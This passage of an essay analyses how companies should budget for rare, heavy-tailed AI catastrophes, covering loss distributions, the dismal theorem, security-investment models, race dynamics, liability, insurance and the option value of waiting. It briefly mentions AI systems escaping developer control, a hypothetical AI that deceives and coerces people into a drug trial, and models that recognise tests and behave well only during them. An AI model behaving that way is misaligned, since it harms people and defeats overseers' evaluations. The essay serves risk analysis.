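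### Are AI losses heavy-tailed?

The best data come from cyber incidents. In *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) found that the number of personal identities lost per breach had a tail exponent of about 0.7. If the dollar losses in the worked example had that exponent, raising the ceiling from $1 billion to $1 trillion would multiply the expected loss by almost nine.

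The shape of the tail is less certain. According to *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019), the exponent for hacking breaches fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015, but the largest breaches were smaller than a pure Pareto distribution predicts. A Pareto distribution with a ceiling and a lognormal distribution both fitted the data well. The lognormal has no ceiling, but its tail eventually thins faster than a pure Pareto's. Breach sizes must have some ceiling, because hackers can steal only as many identities as exist.

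Financial losses from cyber incidents are also very uneven. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) reports that the mean loss was around 160 times the median and that 0.17% of incidents cost more than $1 billion, about three times the share in the worked example. The ratio of mean to median varies by type of incident. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), it was about 47 for malicious data breaches and 13 for accidental disclosures.

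Evidence about AI itself is much thinner. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, while the worst incidents seemed to become more expensive. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, alleging that false statements by Google's AI search feature had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could harm many customers at once.

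Trout and colleagues conclude that losses from AI agents, which act with little human supervision, "could become heavy-tailed" if people do little to control the extremes. They warn that their incident data are noisy and cover a short period. A few prominent lawsuits cannot establish the shape of a distribution. Trout also works for a company that underwrites AI risks and benefits if customers want more insurance.

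Other recent work assumes a heavy tail or derives one from theory. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts with loss data from ordinary machines and adds a small chance of extreme failure. Experts choose both that chance and the heaviness of the tail. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, works out mathematically when sudden jumps in an AI system's behaviour would produce heavy-tailed damage. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) explains that modellers use such methods because there have been too few AI catastrophes to fit a tail, so they have to borrow data from cloud outages and faulty software updates.

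Insurers act as if AI losses have a heavy tail. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that policy limits and exclusions leave the economy largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks, and Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for catastrophes above $50 billion. But insurers also avoid risks they can't price, so their caution may reflect ignorance as much as evidence of a heavy tail. A heavy tail is plausible for AI losses, but any particular tail exponent a company uses in its budget is an assumption.

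### The dismal theorem

Economists have debated heavy tails most thoroughly over climate change. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes about half or more of the expected harm to tail outcomes. He points out that most dangers people insure against, such as car crashes, are also "extremely unlikely", meaning that their probability is below 5%.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, reached a far more extreme conclusion, which he called the "dismal theorem". In its simplest form, the argument has five steps:

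1. Future consumption is uncertain. Its logarithm follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, in which extreme outcomes are very rare.
2. Nobody knows how wide the curve is. People have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations, so they must allow for the possibility that it is much wider than it looks.
3. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a different curve, called a Student-t distribution. It looks almost the same in the middle but has a heavy tail. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data makes it as thin as the bell curve's.
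4. An extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poorer. In the formula economists usually use, its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
5. Far out in the tail, the value of an extra dollar grows faster than the probability shrinks. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is therefore infinite, and people should be willing to give up nearly everything they have to reduce the danger.

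Weitzman removed the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he tied to something like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. The answer is then finite but depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows. If civilisation is worth 1,000 years of consumption per person, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With a value of 100 years, his rough figure for a single human life, the same formula gives 33%.

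He concluded that an analyst who leaves out the tail has to justify doing so. This directly challenges the argument from low probability, because he thought that, other things being equal, a danger with a tiny probability is harder to ignore when estimates of that probability are vaguer. He listed "runaway computer systems" among a few comparable dangers but considered climate change more critical, though he admitted that this might be little more than intuition.

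### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to a formula for the value of consumption that treats near-zero consumption as infinitely bad. Under that formula, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of it hitting the Earth were 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. He thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, since societies do accept tiny risks of ruin when prevention is too expensive.

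Nordhaus also argued that the tails of real economic disasters are not heavy enough for the theorem to apply. The tail must be heavy relative to people's risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra dollar gains value as they become poorer. Using economic declines in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he estimated a tail exponent of about 4.2, or 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He calculated that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would apply only if risk aversion were at least 4, which he considered higher than people normally show.

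This second argument is weaker than it looks. Nordhaus measured the exponent for the chance of a fall of at least a given size, but his condition uses the exponent of the probability density, which is lower by one. An exponent of 3 therefore gives a risk-aversion threshold of 3, and the largest falls give one of about 2.4, well within the range of 1.5 to 4 that economists commonly use. The most extreme falls in his data also all come from Liberia, so they are a poor basis for estimating the chance of a global collapse.

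Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, showed that a thin tail can justify more spending than a heavy one. He compared two distributions of future warming that both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. One has a heavy Pareto tail and the other a thin exponential tail. He then assumed that beyond some temperature, further warming no longer raises the value of an extra dollar. With a risk aversion of 2, his formulas give these expected values, where 1 is the value of a dollar without warming:

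| Temperature at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Never | 13 | Infinite |

A higher value means people should pay more to limit warming. With a ceiling at 6°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending than the heavy-tailed one because it gives more probability to moderately bad outcomes, such as 3°C. Showing that AI losses have a thin or heavy tail therefore isn't enough to establish whether safety spending is worthwhile.

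Weitzman's 83% already includes a limit on the loss, so pointing out that losses are finite does not fully answer him. As he warned, the result can still depend on a value nobody knows. This is a reason to calculate with several values, but it does not by itself justify the highest budget.

More importantly for budgets, Nordhaus also noted that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but contains no policy for improving it. If nothing can prevent the worst asteroid impacts, they should not affect how much people spend on preventing the others. Likewise, if an AI safety programme would fail in the scenarios used to justify it, those scenarios should not affect its budget.

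### Budgeting for several catastrophes

The tail argument applies to many dangers at once. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10% of GDP if it were the only one, but spending that much on all twelve would take 120% of GDP.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that the problem arises well before the money runs out. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society prevents them. Preventing either one is worth 40% of consumption and costs 35%, so each passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But preventing both is worth 60%, not 80%, because each further sacrifice hurts more as people become poorer. Society should therefore prevent just one, which scores −4.62 on their welfare scale (higher is better), compared with −4.73 for preventing both and −5 for preventing neither.

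Other dangers can also make prevention *more* valuable. Preventing one of the two catastrophes would be worth 40% of consumption, compared with 33% if it were the only threat. The other catastrophe would leave people poorer, so they have more reason to protect what remains.

Starting with the most serious danger and working down the list can give the wrong answer. Martin and Pindyck describe a case in which preventing one catastrophe is worth half of consumption and costs a third, while preventing each of two smaller ones is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the largest, but the best plan is to prevent the two smaller ones and not the largest.

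They also apply the method to seven real dangers, including pandemics, climate change and nuclear terrorism but not AI, using figures they call rough. Each of the seven passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but with a risk aversion of 2, society should prevent only five, leaving out climate change and earthquakes. With a risk aversion of 4, it should prevent climate change but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

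Under their rule, a programme against AI risk would have to be worth about 1.45 times its cost to be added to the other five if risk aversion is 2, and about 4.8 times its cost if risk aversion is 4. Both figures assume its value is measured before society deals with the other five risks. These estimates are rough, but they show why a calculation for AI alone cannot settle a national budget. Jones's 15.8% of GDP, for example, takes no account of what the same people might want to spend on preventing pandemics or nuclear war.

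This matters much less for a single company's programme. Spending $20 million has no noticeable effect on national income, so the ordinary test works if the estimated benefit reflects what others are already doing about other dangers. A company faces a similar problem if its safety programmes together would use a large share of its funds.

### Likely cases and likelihood-impact grids

When losses are heavy-tailed, a budget based on the likely case leaves out most of the expected loss. In the worked example, the median incident costs $1.9 million, so a company with ten incidents a year might plan for $19 million, although its expected annual loss is $110 million.

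A likelihood-impact grid does include rare disasters, but can still rank them too low. Its users typically score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two scores. Suppose that each step on either scale represents a factor of ten, and that the highest impact score covers everything above $1 billion. The worked example then looks like this:

| Cost of incident | How often | Likelihood × impact | Expected loss per year |
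|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | 9 times a year | 5 × 2 = 10 | $23 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | Every 1.4 years | 4 × 3 = 12 | $18 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | Every 17 years | 3 × 4 = 12 | $14 million |
| Over $1 billion | Every 200 years | 2 × 5 = 10 | $55 million |

The largest incidents cause half of the expected loss but tie for the lowest score on the grid. The main fault is that the top severity category has no upper limit, so a $2 billion incident and a $2 trillion one are both rated 5 for severity. Writing estimates in dollars avoids this. A grid, like a bare probability, also leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk.

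When a company cannot defend any particular loss distribution, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends using stress scenarios instead of inventing tail figures, such as the failure of a component that many systems share. The company can estimate what the failure would cost and how much each safeguard would help, even if it can give only a rough range for the probability.

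Nordhaus suggests a way to check whether an analysis has gone far enough into the tail. A planner deciding how far to build from an earthquake fault can start with earthquakes that happen once a century, then include rarer and rarer ones until the best distance stops changing. In the worked example, the expected loss per incident is $5.5 million counting incidents up to $1 billion, $8.2 million counting those up to $1 trillion, and $11 million counting all of them. The expected loss settles slowly, so a company that stops at $1 billion leaves out half of it.

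Even a very heavy tail justifies only limited spending. A programme that prevents a tenth of the incidents above $1 billion would save the company in the worked example $5.5 million a year, so the company should not pay $6 million a year for it. If the tail exponent is 1.3 instead of 1.1, the saving is only about $550,000 a year. Anyone who cites the tail in support of a programme therefore needs to explain which large incidents it would prevent and show that it is worth its cost at other plausible exponents.

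Losses are also limited. A company can't lose more than it owns, though the harm to other people may be far greater, and no disaster can kill more people than are alive. When the loss is limited, a low enough probability makes the justified budget small again. In Weitzman's example, which values civilisation at 1,000 years of consumption, people should pay 83% of consumption if the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%, but only 0.1% if the chance is 1 in a million. Counting all the people who might live in the future would raise the limit enormously, and so raise the budget.

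## Why might a company spend too little even if its estimate is right?

A company can estimate the probability of a disaster correctly and still spend less on preventing it than society would want. To value a safeguard, it multiplies the probability by its own loss, but much of the harm from a large disaster falls on other people. Competition adds to the problem, because a company that pays for safety may help its rivals or fall behind them.

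### How a company justifies a security budget

The best-known method comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They consider a firm that wants to protect some information, such as a customer list. Without further spending, an attack succeeds with probability *v*. Spending *z* lowers that probability to *S*(*z*, *v*). If *L* is the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks, the net benefit of spending is

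[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*.

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Suppose a breach would cost a company $400,000 (*L*), and that spending $100,000 on security would halve the chance of a breach, while spending $200,000 would cut it to a third of its current level. If attacks now succeed half the time, the expected loss is $200,000 and the best budget is about $41,000. If they succeed a quarter of the time or less, the best budget is zero, because even the first dollar spent would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar. A low enough probability therefore justifies spending nothing in this example, but the threshold is 25%, which few people would call negligible, and it depends on how well the security works.

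Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of curves, the best budget never exceeds about 37% (1/*e*) of the expected loss. A simple case shows where this limit comes from. If each dollar removes the same fraction *k* of the remaining risk, the best budget is ln(*y*)/*y* of the expected loss, where *y* is *k* times that loss. This share peaks at 1/*e*, when *y* = *e*. Gordon told Smith Brain Trust (2022) that the US Better Business Bureau had recommended the model to small firms.

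The 37% limit does not hold for every plausible curve. Kjell Hausken published the first counterexamples, using curves of a different shape. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, then found curves that meet all the original conditions but for which the best budget approaches 50%. When he relaxed one technical condition, it approached 100%. His examples resemble threats that enough money can eliminate. If $95 million would eliminate an expected loss of $100 million, and each dollar removed an equal part of it, the company should spend the $95 million. The best budget can also be higher when an intelligent attacker weighs costs and benefits too. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), a defender facing such an attacker may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss.

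The rule remains a fair default for everyday security, since *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that mathematicians have extended it to many other curves. But Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses because they assumed the firm is indifferent to risk. They also assumed security has no fixed costs. So a manager can't cite 37% as a ceiling on spending against an AI catastrophe.

The ceiling would seldom matter anyway. For a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $500 billion loss, the ceiling of 37% of the expected loss is about $184 million, far more than the programme's $20 million cost. The company's choice of whose losses to count in *L* matters much more.

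### Losses larger than the company

Because a company cannot lose more than it owns, it bears only part of a heavy-tailed loss. In the earlier Pareto example, where the average incident costs $11 million, a company with assets *A* bears only

*m* + *m*/(*α* − 1) × [1 − (*m*/*A*)^(*α* − 1)],

where *m* is the minimum loss ($1 million) and *α* the tail exponent (1.1). With $1 billion of assets this comes to about $6 million, of which $5.5 million comes from incidents up to $1 billion. The rest comes from larger ones, which would cost the company everything it owns. Other people bear the remaining $5 million:

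| Company's assets | Expected loss it bears per incident | Expected loss others bear |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $4.7 million | $6.3 million |
| $1 billion | $6.0 million | $5.0 million |
| $10 billion | $7.0 million | $4.0 million |
| $1 trillion | $8.5 million | $2.5 million |

The distortion is worst for safeguards against the largest disasters. The earlier programme, which prevents a tenth of the incidents above $1 billion, saves $5.5 million a year in total but saves the company with $1 billion of assets only $500,000 a year. The company would therefore refuse to pay $1 million for it. The same company would correctly value a programme against small incidents.

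Lawyers call a party that cannot pay for the harm it causes "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person has the same incentive to be careful as if the harm were only $30,000. Likewise, an electricity company with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, but spend too little on making it safe. In Shavell's model, a party with few enough assets takes no care at all.

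The $20 million programme saves $50 million on average if the whole $500 billion loss is counted, so it is worth funding. But a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so the programme saves it only $5 million on average. If the company cares only about its own money, it should refuse, as should any such company worth less than $200 billion.

The largest AI companies may be above that line. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars. But much of that value is expected future profit, which a disaster could destroy before any victim was paid. Some harms are also too large for any company to pay for. At $10 million per life, a million deaths come to $10 trillion. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, the company has no financial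 reason to care whether the harm grows.

These figures all assume that the company pays for the damage until its money runs out. Without legal liability, it may pay for very little. If nine-tenths of the damage in each incident falls on outsiders who cannot sue, even a very rich company counts only $1.1 million of the $11 million average as its own cost.

### When safety also protects competitors

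Sometimes the outsiders who benefit from a safeguard are competitors. An accident at one AI company could bring restrictions on all of them, and one company's published safety research can help everyone. Suppose that each of two companies can buy a measure that costs 6 and lowers *both* companies' expected losses by 5. One company's gain then depends on what the other does:

| | The other buys | The other does not |
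|---|---|---|
| This company buys | 4 | −1 |
| This company does not | 5 | 0 |

Each company is better off by 1 if it does not buy the measure, whatever the other does. So neither buys and both gain 0, although each would gain 4 if both bought. Better forecasts would not help, because both companies already know the figures. A binding agreement would solve the problem, and so would a merger, since a single owner would pay 6 to save 10. If the measure cost 4, each company would buy it whatever the other did. Lentso (2025) finds similar free-riding in a version of the Gordon-Loeb model with two connected firms.

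A company with rivals may also spend too little on safety because safety work slows it down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Enmity, *e*, measures how much the teams mind losing, from 0 (they do not care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster).

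When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team deciding whether to cut safety slightly compares two effects:

1. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*.
2. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway. With *n* teams the chance of that is 1/*n*, so the cost is *ε*/*n*.
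3. The two balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, or zero if the formula gives a safety level of 1 or more.

With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Every team in the model knows exactly how dangerous its choice is, yet most of these races are still more likely than not to end badly. The model assumes that one winner takes everything and that each team chooses its safety level only once, so the percentages are not forecasts.

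Firms may do better if they can observe and respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Getting ahead of safety research exposes both firms to a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is high, fear of the disaster makes the firms hold back without government intervention, but when it is low, they race.

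Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that the risk must be very high before firms will slow down. Suppose that racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and that safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. Slowing to the pace of safety research would then reduce the firms' profit growth by 5 percentage points a year. Even if they cooperated perfectly, they would earn more by racing unless it brought a disaster risk of at least 5% a year, or about 39% over a decade. A 1% annual risk would alarm almost any government, but it would not make these firms slow down. This result assumes that the firms care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint becomes easier if firms also care about society's losses.

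Knowing about rivals reduces the danger in this model but increases it in Armstrong and colleagues' race. In this model, a firm that sees a rival speeding up can respond, which discourages the rival from trying. The longer firms hide their newest systems, the more they gain by cheating. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, each team decides only once and nobody can respond, so learning that a rival is close only tempts a team to cut corners.

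Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave as the race models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The experiment used an idealised game, so it doesn't show how large the effect is inside an AI company.

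AI companies describe their own position in similar terms. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The obstacle, according to Fudenberg and Koh, is each firm's fear that a rival will press ahead if it slows down. Mills adds that the companies must outpace competitors to earn a return on their spending, and must keep customers from moving to cheaper models that anyone can download. A company may exaggerate this pressure because it is a convenient excuse. The two-company game also suggests that competition doesn't justify refusing a safeguard that pays for itself.

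### Making companies pay for the harm

Courts can bring outsiders' losses back into a company's calculation. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, ruling on a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour, proposed a test for negligence. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of the accident *P* times the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so *P* should be how much the precaution reduces the probability of harm. The rule is then the same cost-benefit test as before, except that *L* includes everyone's losses. A company that refused the $20 million programme would be negligent under this test, even if the harm was unlikely, because the programme prevents $50 million of expected harm.

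The negligence rule also works better than strict liability for companies that could not pay in full. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Buying the programme lowers its expected payment by only a tenth, so the purchase makes sense only if it has at least $200 billion of assets. Under negligence, a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If a court would accept the programme as proper care, buying it removes the whole 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin and makes sense for any company with more than $20 billion.

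To find a company negligent, however, a court has to know what proper care is. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that negligence liability would only make AI developers adopt well-established practices, and that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems safe. He prefers strict liability because it rewards companies for finding new ways to reduce risk. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he adds that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters too large for anyone to compensate.

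His solution is to charge companies for catastrophes that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. It divides that $2 billion among the victims as punitive damages, giving each $20 million on top of compensation for their harm, so that the company pays for the risk while it still has money.

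American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let them greatly exceed the ordinary damages, but here they would be 200 times as large. Juries would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed.

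A harder problem for liability is that some dangerous systems may cause no smaller accident before a catastrophe. If only one in ten equally dangerous systems caused one, companies would pay on average for a tenth of the risk they created, unless courts multiplied the awards by ten. Weil also concedes, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophe. And it is hard to hold a company liable for the harm it does by making its rivals hurry.

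### Insurance and the new state laws

Insurance could make a company pay for risk before anything goes wrong, but a company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has little reason to buy it voluntarily. In Shavell's first example, 70% of the premium would pay for harm that the buyer would otherwise leave to the victims. Weil therefore wants legislators to require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer could not release a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to cover itself.

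Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory liability insurance tends to make companies more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful when insurers cannot. An insurer can easily ask whether an AI company has filters against biological weapons. But it might not have noticed that Anthropic's filters failed to cover some contractors for eleven months, because Anthropic itself did not notice.

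Insurers have been moving away from AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If insurers will not sell liability cover for AI, a law requiring it would in effect ban any company that cannot insure itself. Governments avoided this outcome for nuclear power by capping what operators owe, as the United States did in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Weil opposes copying that law for AI because a cap would remove developers' reason to care about the worst disasters.

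Two American states have passed laws aimed directly at such disasters. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of the dangers the law lists, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its definition of "critical harm" was similar, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

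Neither definition includes a numerical probability, so a company can still argue that a danger is too unlikely to be "foreseeable and material". California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, but it does not specify how much they must spend. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is too small by itself to justify a $20 million programme. The published plans could matter more, because victims might use them in court as evidence of what a company knew and had promised to do.

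### Do reputation and customers already reward safety?

The case for underspending is weaker if accidents cost companies much more than fines and damages. *Investing in Cybersecurity* advises firms to include lawsuits and sales lost to a damaged reputation when they estimate the cost of a breach. For a valuable company, these losses can exceed the harm to outsiders. If an embarrassing failure did $10 million of harm but lowered the value of a $1 trillion company by 1%, the company would lose $10 billion. It would have reason to spend more on preventing such failures than the harm to outsiders would justify. Customers also want AI systems that are reliable and obey instructions, and some of the work that makes a system useful also makes it safer. People who run AI companies may care about more than profit, and they have a personal reason to prevent disasters large enough to kill them.

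Market pressure on a company to spend on safety is probably strongest for frequent, visible failures and weakest for rare catastrophes. A business that notices a model leaking its data or ignoring its instructions can switch to another supplier, but it cannot easily tell how well a company protects its models from theft or tests them for hidden abilities. It also has no personal reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a terrorist attack somebody else. And a ruined reputation, like a lawsuit, can cost a company no more than the company is worth.

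A company can find out how much this matters for a particular programme by valuing it twice, first counting only its own losses, including damage to its reputation, and then counting everybody's. If the $20 million programme is worth its cost only when everybody's losses are counted, the company is refusing to fund it because other people would bear most of the loss, not because the probability of disaster is low.

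## When is it rational to wait for better evidence?

A safety programme can be worth its cost today and still be worth postponing if the company will soon know whether it needs the programme and can still act in time. This is the best case for the "not yet" in the argument from low probability.

### Option value

The theory comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and separately the French economist Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares acting now with never acting, and leaves out the possibility of deciding later with more information. Option value is the gain from keeping that possibility open.

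OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that could become farmland. Suppose, using invented numbers, that farming would be worth 50 in each of two periods. The forest is worth 20 in the first period and either 120 or 10 in the second, with equal probability, depending on what scientists find in it. Clearing it now yields 100. Preserving it for good yields 85 on average, so an ordinary analysis favours clearing. But a government that waits one period can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if not, which yields 105 on average (20 plus the average of 120 and 50). The option value is the gain over the better of the two immediate choices, which here is 5.

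Waiting is worthwhile here because the government will learn something that could change its decision. The OECD points out that waiting would have no benefit if nobody could find out what the forest was worth.

In the forest example, only clearing is irreversible, so leaving the forest standing clearly keeps the options open. With safety spending, both choices can be irreversible. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes the same problem for pollution. Money spent on cleaner equipment cannot be recovered, which is a reason to wait. But ecosystem damage may be permanent, and that favors acting early, even when the policy looks too expensive under an ordinary analysis. Which reason is stronger depends on the case.

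Pindyck's simplest model strongly supports waiting. In it, the harm from each unit of pollution fluctuates randomly, and society can pay a sunk cost to end emissions. Society should act only when the harm reaches *γ*/(*γ* − 1) times the level that would justify acting under an ordinary analysis, where *γ* falls as the fluctuations grow. With a discount rate of 4%, no upward trend and annual fluctuations of 20%, *γ* is 2, so society should wait until the harm is twice the ordinary threshold.

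But in that model the harm accumulates gradually and everyone can see its current level. A society that waits too long suffers some extra pollution and can then act. A company cannot get back stolen model weights, and nobody can respond after human extinction.

The sunk cost of safety work also varies. If the danger turns out to be small, a company can recover part of what it committed by reassigning researchers and ending its rental of computing power. A specially built secure data centre has few other uses, so less of its cost can be recovered.

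### Delaying the technology instead

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to AI. In their model, a new technology makes the economy grow faster but may have a disastrous flaw. If the disaster happens, some of the industries that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether there is a flaw, but every year without a disaster is mildly good news. If *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming and *λ* is the rate at which it would strike if so, then

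d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

In their numerical example, *μ* starts at 20% and *λ* is 5% a year, so a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. The formula implies that one quiet year lowers the probability only from 20% to about 19%, and that twenty quiet years lower it to about 8%.

Because people learn slowly, the best plan is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology would do more damage. Private firms that bear only part of the damage adopt it too quickly.

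In this model, the delay applies to using the technology, not to protecting against it. Uncertainty is a reason to delay whichever step is harder to reverse. A company that postpones safeguards "until we know more" while releasing stronger AI models on schedule therefore has to explain why spending on safeguards is harder to reverse than the releases.

The 40 and 60 years are not a timetable for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology, but note that people might learn more by using it in a few industries first. They also leave out safeguards against misuse. If safeguards worked, faster adoption could be optimal, so they may be worth buying partly because they would shorten the wait.

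### How reliable does the warning have to be?

A small example shows when it is rational for a company to wait. In the example, there is a 10% chance that the world is dangerous. If it is, there is a 20% chance of losing 1,000, so the expected loss without protection is 20. Protection costs 15 and prevents the entire loss.

Paying now costs 15. Alternatively, the company can wait for a warning, which appears only in the dangerous world and arrives in time with probability *w*. The expected cost of waiting has two parts:

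1. If the world is dangerous and the warning arrives in time, the company pays 15. This contributes 0.1 × *w* × 15 = 1.5*w*.
2. If the world is dangerous and no warning arrives in time, the company is exposed. This contributes 0.1 × (1 − *w*) × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20(1 − *w*).

Waiting is better if 1.5*w* + 20(1 − *w*) is less than 15, which means that *w* must exceed 27%. A warning that usually fails is good enough, because waiting saves the whole 15 in the nine cases out of ten where the world is safe. Cheaper protection needs a much better warning:

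| Cost of protection | Waiting is better if *w* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 91% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 15 | 27% |
| 19 | 6% |

Protection that costs more than 20 is not worth buying today. Once a warning has come, protection is worth buying at a cost of up to 200, the expected loss in the dangerous world. So a company can be right to put off buying a safeguard priced between 20 and 200, but wrong to rule it out permanently.

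False alarms make waiting less attractive. If the warning also appears in 20% of safe worlds, the company will sometimes pay 15 unnecessarily, so waiting is worthwhile only if *w* exceeds 42%, rather than 27%. A company that bears only a quarter of the loss will put off protection that costs 2 whenever *w* exceeds 63%, although waiting is better for society only if *w* exceeds 91%.

Getting the warning in time is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a warning always comes before the disaster, and the time between them is exponentially distributed with a mean of two years. If the company starts building when the warning comes, protection that takes one year to build has a 61% chance of being ready before the disaster, compared with 22% for protection that takes three years. If protection costs 15, the company can wait to build the one-year protection but should start on the three-year protection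 now.

A decision-maker who waits could also pay for some preparation. Suppose that spending 1 today on designs and supplier contracts cuts the building time from three years to one. The expected cost of waiting, including the preparation, then falls from 15.9 to 9.8, which is less than paying 15 now. Before the Fukushima disaster, TEPCO asked for further study of the tsunami risk but took no such steps in the meantime.

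For AI, *w* may be lowest where the danger is greatest. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them would produce no warning, and a theft of model weights may leave no trace until someone uses them.

### Promises to act later

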